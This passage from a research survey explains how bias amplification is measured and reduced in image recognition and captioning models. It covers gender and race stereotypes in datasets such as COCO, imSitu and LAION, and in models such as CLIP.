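In COCO, for example, men appear in 56% of the images with an oven, so the 2017 formula links ovens with men. But COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so 56% is less than their numbers would predict. The trained model lowered men's share of oven images by ten percentage points, which strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the formula recorded a decrease in bias. Seshadri and colleagues' formula for image generators also uses 50% as its dividing line, so it has the same weakness whenever one gender is much more common overall.

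Keyboards show why the direction of influence matters. Men's share of keyboard images rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions, and Zhao and colleagues listed keyboards among their problematic cases. The error was in the predicted gender, so a developer would need to correct that rather than the keyboard detector. Among images that contained a keyboard, the model labelled 78% as showing a man, when the true figure was 70%. It did not over-predict keyboards in images of men, predicting one in 0.20% of them when 0.32% had one.

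Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure the two directions separately. Let A be a group, such as women, and T a task, such as recognising cooking, with a hat for the model's predictions. The change for each pair is

- gender influencing the task (A → T): Δ = P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A)
- the task influencing gender (T → A): Δ = P(Â | T) − P(A | T)

For women and cooking, the A → T change is the share of women the model predicts are cooking, minus the share who really are. The T → A change is the share of cooking images in which the model predicts a woman, minus the share that really show one. An increase counts as amplification if A and T occur together more often than they would by chance, and a decrease does if they occur together less often. The final score is the average over all pairs. In the painting example, the A → T score is 0.33, which has the right sign.

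They tested the measure by training models on COCO pictures in which they had hidden the people. Without a visible person, gender should have less influence on which objects a model predicts, and the objects should have more influence on the predicted gender. With people fully masked, the A → T score fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051 and the T → A score rose from 0.027 to 0.049, as expected. The 2017 formula, which combined the two directions, showed only an increase, from 0.010 to 0.019.

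These are averages of five training runs, and their confidence intervals are wide. Wang and Russakovsky found that amplification can vary considerably between equally accurate runs, and they recommend reporting confidence intervals. The 2017 averages have none. A difference of 0.01 between two models may therefore be due only to chance variation between training runs.

### What one threshold changed

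Wang and Russakovsky also noticed that the COCO model from 2017 labelled 75.6% of the images as showing men, when only 71.2% did. They adjusted the model's threshold for predicting "man" until the share of images given that label was about right. This single change reduced mean amplification on the test images from 0.040 to 0.001. The corpus-level constraints, one for each object, had only reduced it to 0.021.

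A rough calculation shows why one threshold matters. By the 2017 formula, 86.6% of COCO objects lean towards men. If a model adds 4.4 percentage points to men's share for every object, the score rises for those objects and falls for the other 13.4%, giving a net average of about 0.032. Most of the 0.040 amplification reported for COCO could therefore come from a general tendency to answer "man" too often, which the likeliest-label mechanism would produce in a dataset that is mostly men. The reported figure is poor evidence that the model exaggerated the particular gender associations of keyboards, forks and snowboards.

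The 2017 result on COCO still counts as amplification by the paper's own definition, because the predictions were more male than the training data. Predictions for individual objects could still be inaccurate after the adjustment, despite the average of 0.001, since increases and decreases can cancel out and the formula gives some objects, such as ovens, the wrong sign. The adjustment was also made only for COCO. On imSitu, the model moved "cooking" and "serving" towards women and "tuning" towards men. A general tendency to answer "man" can't produce changes in both directions, so it doesn't explain the cooking example.

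### Model size, training time and ease of recognition

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, investigated why some models amplify bias more than others. They used artificial groups so that they could set the bias in the data exactly. They took standard collections of small pictures of clothing, animals and objects, and assigned half of the categories to a positive class and half to a negative one. They then inverted some of the images, like photographic negatives, and treated inverted and normal images as two groups. In one typical setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion doesn't change what a picture shows, but a model can use it as a shortcut to guess the class. The researchers measured amplification with the A → T score.

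Amplification was zero when the groups were evenly spread across the classes, and near zero or slightly negative when group completely determined class. In between, it generally rose with the bias in the data until that bias was nearly total.

Both small and large models amplified more than medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small model depends on whatever is easiest to detect, here the inversion, while a large one can learn the real differences between the classes and still use the inversion to make its answers more confident. The settings that minimised amplification weren't quite those that maximised accuracy. Minimising amplification took almost three times as much weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model simple, as maximising accuracy. More data reduced amplification beyond a certain point, but models trained on very small samples also amplified little, probably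 because they hadn't learned the association.

Amplification was strongest early in training. The models quickly became accurate on images that fitted the bias and learned the exceptions more slowly. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model had to recognise whether a picture was inverted and the picture's content defined the group, the early predictions were less biased than the data. They also blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group, and varied how visible each was. The models amplified the bias when the group was clearly easier to see than the class, and weakened it when the group was hard to see.

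The results on the masked COCO images fit the same principle. When people were hidden, gender was harder to recognise and had less influence on the predicted objects, while the objects had more influence on the predicted gender. This is useful support because Hall and colleagues used no pictures labelled by gender or race, and their tasks had only two classes and two groups. If the principle holds for photographs of people generally, amplification should be worst when a person's apparent gender is easy to recognise but the activity is hard to recognise.

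In *When Majority Rules, Minority Loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyze the early stage of training mathematically. They split a model's total error into parts from the majority group and a much smaller minority. Because the majority's part is so much larger, nearly every correction that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's. Training therefore first approaches what they call a stereotypical predictor, the model that would result from training on the majority's data alone. The model that accounts for both groups is close to this one, but the remaining corrections are tiny, so reaching it can take a long time.

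In one experiment, Bachoc and colleagues trained a network on the majority alone, then continued with all the data, in which the minority made up about 3% of the images. The network needed 469 further passes through the data to reach the fairer solution, although its parameters changed by only 0.6% in relative terms. The researchers describe a few hundred passes as a standard training budget, so developers who stop early to save money may stop while the model is still strongly biased, and its overall accuracy may barely reflect that bias.

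### Why balancing the data is not enough

An obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of women and men for every activity, so that there is no skew to amplify. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tests this remedy with a measure called leakage. A second model, the attacker, is trained to predict the gender of the person in a picture from a list of labels alone. If the attacker does better than chance with the correct labels, the dataset leaks gender. If it does better still with the recognition model's outputs, the recognition model has increased the leakage.

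The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a recognition model's mistakes obscure information. Wang and colleagues therefore add random errors to the correct labels until the labels are only as accurate as the model. Amplification is the attacker's accuracy with the model's outputs minus its accuracy with these altered labels. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for models that predicted objects or activities but not gender. A random guess would be right 50% of the time.

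| Training data | Images of men | Images of women | Correct labels | Labels with random errors | Model outputs | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 | 6,601 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 | 3,078 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 | 10,102 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 | 7,342 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

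After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the models' outputs still revealed a good deal, and amplification barely changed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled things in the pictures. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children also appear more often with women than with men, so the model will predict cooking too often for women, even if the training set has equal numbers of male and female cooks. Balancing requires labels, and COCO has them for only 80 kinds of object.

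Two features of the design make the exact figures less certain. Balancing removed almost three-quarters of the COCO images, and Hall and colleagues later found that training set size itself affects amplification. The attacker also received yes-or-no labels from the dataset but graded scores from the model. Graded scores can carry more information, so this mismatch probably inflates every figure in the last column. It is less likely to explain why balancing made so little difference, because the study used the same procedure for both versions of each dataset.

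Leino and colleagues describe a similar case involving race, in which Stock and Cissé (2017) tested models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Black and white people appeared about equally often in ImageNet's basketball pictures, yet 78% of the images that a model classified as basketball included Black people and 44% included white people. Of the basketball pictures the model failed to recognise, 90% included white people and 20% included Black people.

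Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) also prove in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* that amplification can occur with two groups of equal size. But they define amplification differently, as a gap in errors between groups that is wider than separate models for each group would produce, so their result concerns unequal accuracy more than stereotypes.

Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training. While the recognition model learned its task, a second network was trained to predict gender from its internal features, and the recognition model was penalised whenever those predictions were accurate. Amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while a standard accuracy score fell by one to two points. Covering every person in the COCO images with a black box reduced amplification slightly less, to 5.3 points, and lowered accuracy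 by twelve points, partly because the boxes also hid nearby objects.

The corpus-level constraints did not reduce leakage. For the COCO model that also predicted gender, amplification measured by leakage was 12.9 points without the constraints and 13.2 with them. The constraints had roughly halved amplification by the 2017 formula, so a developer who relied on that formula alone could believe the problem was half solved even though the outputs revealed as much about gender as before.

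### Newer measures

Recent work has mostly tried to combine the strengths of these measures. Leakage works on balanced data but does not separate the two directions. The directional score separates them but finds nothing when the labels are balanced. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, apply the attacker in each direction, first to the true labels and then to the model's predictions, and calculate

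DPA = (model bias − dataset bias) / (model bias + dataset bias),

where each bias is the attacker's success. They trained models on a balanced set of COCO images and gradually hid the people. A separate analysis of one model found that it relied more and more on the background to predict gender, including skis and ski poles, which were not among the labelled objects. Its T → A score on the new measure rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while the formulas of 2017 and 2021 returned zero throughout.

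| Measure | Works on balanced labels | Separates the two directions | Shows a reduction in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | no | no | yes |
| Wang and colleagues (leakage) | yes | no | yes |
| Wang and Russakovsky | no | yes | yes |
| Tokas and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |

The table follows the assessment by Tokas and colleagues, and its last column doesn't account for wrong signs like the one for ovens. Their measure, DPA, also has drawbacks. It gives one figure per direction for the whole dataset, so it can't measure amplification for a single pair such as women and cooking. Because it divides by the total bias, any rise from zero scores 1, the maximum, however small. It also counts a dataset as unbiased only if every combination of group and task is equally common. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and a quarter of each are hired, the data are biased by DPA's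 definition but not by that of the 2021 directional score. Tokas and colleagues recommend the 2021 score for such cases.

The 2017 formula also compares predictions on the test images with labels from the training images, so it counts any difference between the two sets as amplification. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) instead compare predictions with the true labels of the same test images. On their version of COCO, an ordinary model scored 0.84 and one trained with their bias-reduction method scored 0.10. But the new score averages the size of the gaps and ignores their direction, so a model that weakens a stereotype scores as badly as one that strengthens it by the same amount. Its weights also give rare attributes more influence, although these are the hardest to estimate. Captions need their own measures, such as the directional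 one in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025).

It is harder to decide which data to compare a model with when the model was pretrained on web data. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) used leakage to measure amplification in three classifiers built on CLIP, with 200 imSitu verbs. Amplification was 7.1 points for CLIP with no training on imSitu and 8.7 for a network trained on CLIP's embeddings. It was 8.2 for a third classifier, which first described each image by concepts such as "a stove" and then used those to choose a verb. Adversarial training and a limit on the number of concepts together reduced amplification by 28% with little loss of accuracy.

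Tong and colleagues reasonably take the 7.1 points as evidence of bias already inside CLIP. But the difference isn't evidence that CLIP amplifies its own training data, because the comparison is with imSitu's labels and CLIP learned from 400 million other images and captions. Its outputs reveal more about gender than imSitu's labels would suggest, but CLIP may simply be reproducing a stronger association from the web.

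## Captions that guess gender and race from context

A recognition model has to choose from a fixed list of labels, but a captioning model can write "a person" when someone's gender is unclear. Models trained on COCO often write "man" or "woman" anyway, partly because the human annotators did. More than half the words for people in COCO's training captions are gendered, and some annotators wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender the photograph didn't show.

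A captioning model writes one word at a time, assigning a probability to each word in its vocabulary based on the whole image and the caption so far. Training raises the probability of the word the annotator used, but doesn't specify which part of the image should justify it. If most snowboarders in the training captions are men, the board is useful evidence for "man", and it may be the only evidence when the rider is a distant blur. The model can also produce a correct word for a bad reason. If it writes "man" because it detects a laptop, it will be right when a man is at the desk but will mislabel a woman sitting there.

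### Making the model look at the person

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduces Equalizer, a captioning model meant to base gender words on the person. It adds two penalties, or losses, to ordinary training.

The first is the appearance confusion loss. COCO includes outlines of the people in its images, so the researchers could paint over each person with the image's average colour. Wherever the human caption has "man" or "woman", the penalty for the painted image is

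|P(woman) − P(man)|.

The first loss is zero only if the model assigns "man" and "woman" equal probability. The second, the confident loss, uses the original image. If the annotator wrote "woman", the penalty is roughly P(man) / P(woman). Probabilities of 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person" give a penalty of 0.4. "Person" doesn't appear in the ratio, so this loss doesn't penalize neutral wording.

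Equalizer reduced the share of captions with the wrong gender from 12.8% to 7.0% on one test set, and from 19.3% to 8.1% on another with equal numbers of women and men. Training the ordinary model on equal numbers of women and men barely helped.

| Model | People shown | Right gender | Wrong gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | women | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Equalizer | women | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% |
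| Ordinary | men | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Equalizer | men | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

The ordinary model described a third of the women as men. Equalizer corrected most of those errors, but for men it mainly replaced correct gender words with neutral ones. Errors fell from 27.7% to 18.1% in kitchen images, but rose from 7.3% to 8.1% in snowboarding images and from 7.2% to 11.3% in baseball images. Most of the people in the snowboarding and baseball images are men, so guessing from the equipment was usually right, and a model that stops doing so may lose accuracy.

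To test which parts of an image affected the models' choice of gender word, Burns and colleagues blanked out one square at a time and recorded how far the word's probability fell. They counted a success if the square that caused the largest drop lay on a person. For the word "man", the success rate rose from 40% to 51% with Equalizer, compared with 17.5% for a random point. Even Equalizer therefore relied most on something other than the person about half the time. When the researchers painted over the people in the test images, Equalizer still used male words in about twice as many captions as female words.

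The error rates depend on labels taken from the human captions. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) checked 5,413 such labels against new annotations and found that 32% of the images could not be reliably given a single gender, for example because the person was too small. Some of the counted errors may therefore be disagreements with a caption writer who was also guessing.

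### Skin tone and word choice

Captions seldom mention race, so Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky collected their own labels. They had three online workers judge the skin tone and gender of each of 28,315 people in COCO images, using the six-step skin scale from *Gender Shades* and the options male, female and unsure. They took the majority answer, grouped the lightest three steps as "lighter" and the others as "darker", and generally gave each image the label of its largest person. Lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people 7.5 to 1. Of the 15,762 images, 226 (1.4%) were of darker-skinned women. Most of the workers were white, but workers from different racial groups disagreed about skin tone no more than workers from the same group.

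The study compared three older captioning models with three newer ones built on transformers, the design behind today's language models. Four of the six, including all the newer ones, scored slightly higher on images of lighter-skinned people on a measure of how closely captions match the wording of human ones. The gaps were 1.9 to 3.2 points, for models that scored above 90 overall. A measure of whether captions get the objects, their attributes and their relations right showed no difference. The models seem to have recognised the contents of images of lighter- and darker-skinned people equally well, with the captions differing mainly in wording.

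Word choice is harder to compare because lighter- and darker-skinned people appeared in different scenes, with lighter-skinned people more often indoors. The researchers therefore painted over the people, paired each image of a darker-skinned person with a similar scene showing a lighter-skinned person, and kept the closest 40% of pairs. Human captions for these 876 images were slightly more positive about lighter-skinned people, averaging 0.073 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, against 0.059 for darker-skinned people. The models didn't widen that gap, mostly because their captions were blander.

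The researchers also tested how well a classifier could tell the two groups' captions apart using the 100 most common words, excluding racial terms. Its score is the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair of captions, one from each group, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 61.8% on human captions, 62.8% to 65.9% on the older models' captions and 64.4% to 68.0% on the newer models'. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky conclude that more advanced models are more likely to describe the groups in different words. The evidence for a trend is weak, since the ranges overlap, the margins of error reach four points and one newer model, Oscar, scored below one of the older ones. Some of the differences in wording were innocuous, such as "road" instead of "street".

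The use of explicit racial terms is a rarer but clearer example of behavior found only in a newer model. Human annotators mentioned race for 0.54% of people who appeared to be Black and 0.03% of those who appeared to be white. None of the older models used racial terms. One of the newer models used racial or cultural terms in 14 captions, and the human captions for ten of those images had none. It described one farmers' market as a street scene with a Mexican restaurant.

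### Stereotypes in the rest of the sentence

A caption can state a person's gender correctly and still describe them in stereotyped terms. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) proposed a measure of this called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), which adapts the leakage test for recognition models to whole sentences.

The researchers first replace every gender word in the human and machine captions with the same blank marker. People use a wider vocabulary than captioning models, so the researchers also blank out any word in the human captions that the model never uses. They then train one classifier to guess gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the machine captions. For each new caption, the score is the classifier's confidence in its answer if the answer is right, and zero if it is wrong. LIC is the average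 score for the machine captions minus the average for the human captions, usually multiplied by 100.

Here is an invented example with four images.

| Person | Human caption | Score | Machine caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | "A ___ waits for a bus in the rain" | 0.55 | "A ___ holding an umbrella" | 0.75 |
| Woman | "A ___ mends a bicycle" | 0 | "A ___ with a bike" | 0 |
| Man | "A ___ eats lunch outdoors" | 0.60 | "A ___ eating a pizza" | 0.70 |
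| Man | "A ___ rests on a snowy slope" | 0.65 | "A ___ on a snowboard" | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.45 | | 0.55 |

LIC is 55 − 45, or 10. Both classifiers get three answers right, but the machine captions mention things more strongly associated with one gender, so the second classifier is more confident. If captions revealed nothing about gender, a classifier would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, and its score would be 25.

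All nine models that Hirota and colleagues tested amplified gender bias by this measure, with LIC scores from 3.7 to 11.8. Equalizer's two added losses reduced gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised its LIC from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest of the nine. The researchers suggest that training the model to get gender right also led it to write other words associated with that gender, even when the image didn't support them. A directional measure of gender's influence on the objects mentioned rose too, but only from 0.17 to 0.20 on a scale multiplied by 100, so the explanation remains tentative. Oscar had the second-highest LIC, at 9.2, but the fewest gender errors, at 1.4%, so counting only those errors would have made both models look much less biased.

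Hirota and colleagues also hid the people, and the object most associated with gender, in the images given to Oscar. Gender was still detectable in its captions, which scored 39.0, compared with 48.5 for the full images. They conclude that the language part of the model produces much of the bias. That may be true, but the rest of the scene was still visible and could also have suggested gender. Human captions of the full images scored about the same, 39.3, so this result doesn't show that the language part adds bias beyond what people write.

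### Problems with the score

A model's LIC score depends on the encoder that turns each caption into numbers for the classifier. One captioning model, NIC, scored 3.7 with an encoder trained from scratch and −0.8 with a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, so the same captions count as amplifying bias under one encoder and reducing it under the other. But Equalizer scored highest and NIC lowest with all three encoders tested.

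Like the leakage measure it adapts, LIC can't show whether a model wrote "woman" because of a knife or "knife" because of a woman. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* proposes a replacement, DBAC, that measures the two directions separately. For one, it hides gender words and predicts gender from the remaining text. For the other, it hides object words and predicts the objects. It adjusts the classifiers' accuracy for how common the genders and objects are, then compares machine captions with human ones using the same formula as DPA.

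DBAC also replaces a word in a human-written caption that the model never uses with a close equivalent if there is one, so "tire" might become "wheel". LIC would instead turn both "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" into "changing a [blank]" and lose the difference between them.

For gender, DBAC varied 84% less than LIC across six encoders trained from scratch and 70% less across four pretrained ones. It also passed a masking test like the one for the 2021 directional score. As the researchers hid more of the people in one model's input images, DBAC's score for the influence of objects on gender rose from 10 to 33 (multiplied by 100), while LIC ended near zero.

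Measured by DBAC, gender had less influence on objects in all 13 captioning models tested than in the human captions, but objects had more influence on gender in eight of them. Equalizer weakened the influence of gender on objects much less than NIC did, with a score of −9 compared with −44. By both LIC and DBAC, Equalizer ties its other words more closely to gender than a simpler model does, but the result is worse than human captions only by LIC. The DBAC comparison omits the intermediate model that had Equalizer's extra training but not its two losses, so the losses may not explain the whole difference.

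DBAC also has a weakness, because its calculation assumes that object words carry nearly all the relevant information in a caption. Captions that describe women as "posing" with a motorcycle and men as "riding" it would violate that assumption, and a measure of whole sentences should catch this kind of stereotype.

### What current models write

Captioning models now misidentify the gender of clearly visible women and men at nearly the same rate. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six openly available vision-language models on 2,130 COCO images, half of women and half of men. Error rates for women and men differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 30 for the ordinary model in 2018. Part of the improvement may come from easier images, since the researchers kept only those with one person and an unambiguous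 gender label.

The gap can return when a user shows a model a few example captions before asking for a new one. For the model Phi-3.5-vision, eight examples showing only men made the error rate 1.9 points higher for women, and eight showing only women made it 2.1 points higher for men. A standard score for caption quality was almost the same in both cases, so a developer who checked only that score would miss the change. Choosing examples that resemble the new image did not help, because two-thirds of the available examples showed men.

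The same models did much worse when they had to choose a pronoun. Xiang and colleagues gave them an image of a worker and the start of a phrase such as "the doctor and", and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her". One model, MiniCPM, had an error rate 27.5 points higher for women. After the model was given eight examples showing women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. A small gap in captions is therefore poor evidence that a model will treat women and men equally in other tasks.

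Most tests leave out images that hide a person's gender, which give a model the most room to guess. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four open models on generated images of faceless or obscured workers in 15 jobs. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always used gender-neutral words. The fourth, LLaVA, described 80% of delivery drivers and 57% of cleaners as men.

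When told to guess, the models usually answered "male", even for jobs done mostly by women. The four models labelled 88% to 97% of hairdressers and 72% to 97% of babysitters as male, although more than 90% of US workers in both jobs are women. They under-represented women across jobs rather than exaggerating stereotypes, which would have meant labelling the hairdressers female. Stereotypes still affected the answers, since every model labelled all the firefighters male but only 33% to 58% of the nurses.

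Marin-Llobet and colleagues also measured whether the models' internal representations of the images were closer to male or female words. For some jobs, including babysitter, the representations often leaned female even though the model answered "male". The female association was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output. A model can therefore write neutral captions and still have gender associations that another prompt brings out. However, the study forced the models to guess a gender, which is a different task from writing a caption. A human annotator removed images with visible signs of gender, but a faceless figure can still have a build that looks masculine. The four models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so larger commercial systems may behave differently.

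### Whether to leave gender and race out

The studies of gender errors by Burns and colleagues and by Xiang and colleagues do not count a neutral word as an error. A model that always wrote "person" would get a perfect score, however little it told the reader. *BioPro* (2025) uses a measure that penalises this:

composite bias rate = √[N² + (E − E₀)²].

N is the percentage of captions that use gender words when the person's gender is unclear, and E is the percentage when it is visible. E₀ is the value of E before any attempt to reduce bias. Suppose a model uses gender words for 50% of images where gender is unclear and 90% where it is visible. Its score is 50, and always writing "person" would worsen it to 90. But the measure counts gender words without checking whether they are correct, so a model could still score well if it called every woman a man when her gender was visible.

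Some companies have omitted gender from captions and labels. In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021), Hanley, Barocas and colleagues examined Facebook's automatic alt text, the image descriptions that screen-reader software reads aloud to blind users. Facebook left out gender because it considered gender more complex and personal than what a photograph shows. It also worried that blind users, unable to check the descriptions, might make an embarrassing remark based on a wrong one. A company representative said the system would need especially high confidence before suggesting a label for race. In 2020, Google's image-labelling service also replaced "man" and "woman" with labels such as "person".

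These are good reasons to avoid guessing, but omission withholds information from the people the descriptions are meant to serve. Facebook's system described a photograph of President Kennedy in his car just before his assassination as "Ten people, car". Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 screen-reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and so particularly likely to be misdescribed. The participants wanted more information about people's appearance than they were getting, though not in every description. According to Hanley and colleagues, 24 of the 25 thought AI descriptions would be more respectful if they described appearance instead of presuming identity.

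Guidelines at two museums that Hanley and colleagues studied similarly recommend describing visible skin tone and using "person" unless gender is clearly evident or known. A caption can mention long hair or a dark suit and let readers draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do from a photograph. But someone still has to choose which details to include, and a reader who hears only "person" and "red nail polish" may give the polish too much weight. Appearance can also mislead the software. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), blind users of the description app Be My AI reported that it had misjudged a person's gender after mistaking a hidden ponytail for short hair, and had called a woman with short hair simply "a person".

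The interviews support describing visible features by default, using gender or racial terms when the person has supplied them or the context makes them important, and giving more detail on request. When clothing or distance hides the person, "a snowboarder" is more accurate than a guess. This policy would prevent many wrong labels but not remove the stereotypes that LIC detects, because LIC masks gender words before measuring bias.

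## Stereotypes in web-scraped data and in what models learn from it

COCO's annotators wrote captions to describe the pictures, but most text beside pictures on the web has another purpose, such as selling a product or reporting a news story, and often mentions things the picture doesn't show. CLIP learned from images paired with such text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI's paper introducing the model, acknowledges that CLIP learned many social biases from these unfiltered pairs.

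### How words become attached to groups

LAION-400M, a public dataset modeled on CLIP's training data, comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Its captions are alt text, which web authors write to stand in for an image. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) explains that LAION's makers used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text, then discarded the pairs that scored too low. CLIP's existing associations could therefore affect which pictures of people went into the training data for later models.

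CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce embeddings in the same space, so the model can compare a picture with a sentence by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP's training, which researchers call contrastive, compares every image in a batch with every caption and adjusts the encoders to make each image more similar to its own caption and less similar to the others.

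Suppose a batch includes a picture of a nurse in a hospital corridor and one of a lawyer at a desk. The uniform and the corridor help the model match the first picture with the word "nurse". If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, a feminine face helps too, so training moves the word closer to pictures of women even if no caption mentions gender.

To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a label for each category, such as "a photo of a criminal", and converts the similarities into probabilities:

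P(label j) = exp(100 × cos(image, label j)) / Σ exp(100 × cos(image, label k)),

where the sum runs over all the labels. The factor of 100 magnifies small differences. If one label is 0.02 more similar to the image than another, it becomes about seven times as probable. The probabilities also add up to 1, so one label always wins, even if all of them are wrong.

### Slurs, crime words and missing people

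Older datasets used labels that people had chosen, and some were abusive. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen found in 2019 that ImageNet's labels included "slut" for women and racial slurs for minorities. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew another dataset, Tiny Images, in 2020 after researchers found slurs among its labels.

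Web-scraped captions have no fixed list of labels to check. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, 2021) found images and text involving rape, pornography, racist slurs and malign stereotypes in LAION-400M. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) used hate-detection software to compare that dataset with LAION-2B-en, an English collection of two billion image-text pairs, and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger set. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) estimates that 700 million pairs in the larger set, or nearly 30%, are duplicates, so it contains less new material than its size suggests.

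The most detailed counts of people come from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used software to find people in the 376 million image-text pairs they had recovered and to label each person's perceived gender and race or ethnicity. The software labelled about 200 million people in 108 million images. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women. The race or ethnicity of more than half was unclear, while 28% appeared white, about four times the share of the next largest group, Black people.

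The researchers then selected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in them with the people in the full dataset.

| Perceived group | Relative change in share among pictures with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

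Men probably made up slightly more than half of the pictures where the person's gender was clear to begin with, so a 57% increase would bring their share to about four in five. A picture with a crime word in its caption may show a victim, a police officer or an actor rather than someone who committed a crime. Contrastive training matches the whole caption with the whole image, so it can associate the word with the person in any of these cases.

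The figures for race are less certain than those for gender. Human labellers agreed with the software on race only moderately, though almost as well as they agreed with each other. Girrbach and colleagues trained the software on pictures whose captions mentioned countries and terms related to each racial group, so it may have learned to recognise clothing and settings as well as faces. If it treats a war zone as a sign that a man is Middle Eastern, the figures will overstate the link between Middle Eastern people and violence.

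Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether skews in the data predict associations in a model. They took 2,261 of the social categories that Guilbeault and colleagues had searched for on Google, and calculated women's share of the LAION pictures whose captions named each category. In a CLIP model trained on the same dataset, they then measured how much closer each category's name was to pictures of women than to pictures of men. The correlation between the two measures was 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test pictures, and a similar comparison with Stable Diffusion's images gave 0.80.

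The paper summarizes these results by saying that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias. This percentage is the share of the variation in bias between words that the data can explain, not the share of the bias that comes from the data. A model that exactly doubled every skew in its data would score 100%. The result is good evidence that a model's gender associations follow its data, but it can't show whether the model amplifies them. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

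### Measuring an association

Association tests compare embeddings directly, without asking a model to label or generate anything. They borrow their design from the implicit association test that Guilbeault and colleagues gave their participants. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted the method to images. Their test needs two sets of target images, such as men (X) and women (Y), and two sets of attribute images, such as careers (A) and families (B). For each target image w, it calculates

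s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b),

which is the image's average similarity to the career pictures minus its average similarity to the family pictures. The effect size is

d = [mean s(x) − mean s(y)] / (standard deviation of s over all the target images).

Here is an invented example with four target images.

| Target image | Similarity to careers | Similarity to families | s |
|---|---|---|---|
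| First man | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second man | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| First woman | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Second woman | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The men average 0.15 and the women 0.05. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation, 0.082, gives an effect size, d, of 1.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Neither woman is closer to the family pictures than to the career pictures, and d is positive only because the men are more strongly associated with careers on average. If every value of s were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.2, so a large d doesn't guarantee that the association is strong enough to change what a system does.

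Steed and Caliskan ran 15 tests on each of two models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, which were trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures without labels or captions. Both models associated men more than women with careers (d = 0.62 and 0.74). They also associated Black people with weapons and white people with tools (0.86 and 1.38). The models could only have learned these associations from the pictures themselves, so deleting ImageNet's offensive labels would not have prevented them.

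The test of whether white people were closer than Black people to pleasant images found no significant bias, and the difference pointed the other way in both models. Steed and Caliskan attribute most such results to small samples. That test had only six pictures of each group, but so did the weapons test. The researchers counted p-values up to 0.1 as significant. With 30 results, about three would be expected to pass by chance alone, and 13 did. Most of the 13 associations are therefore probably real, though any one of them could be due to chance.

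### CLIP and photographs of faces

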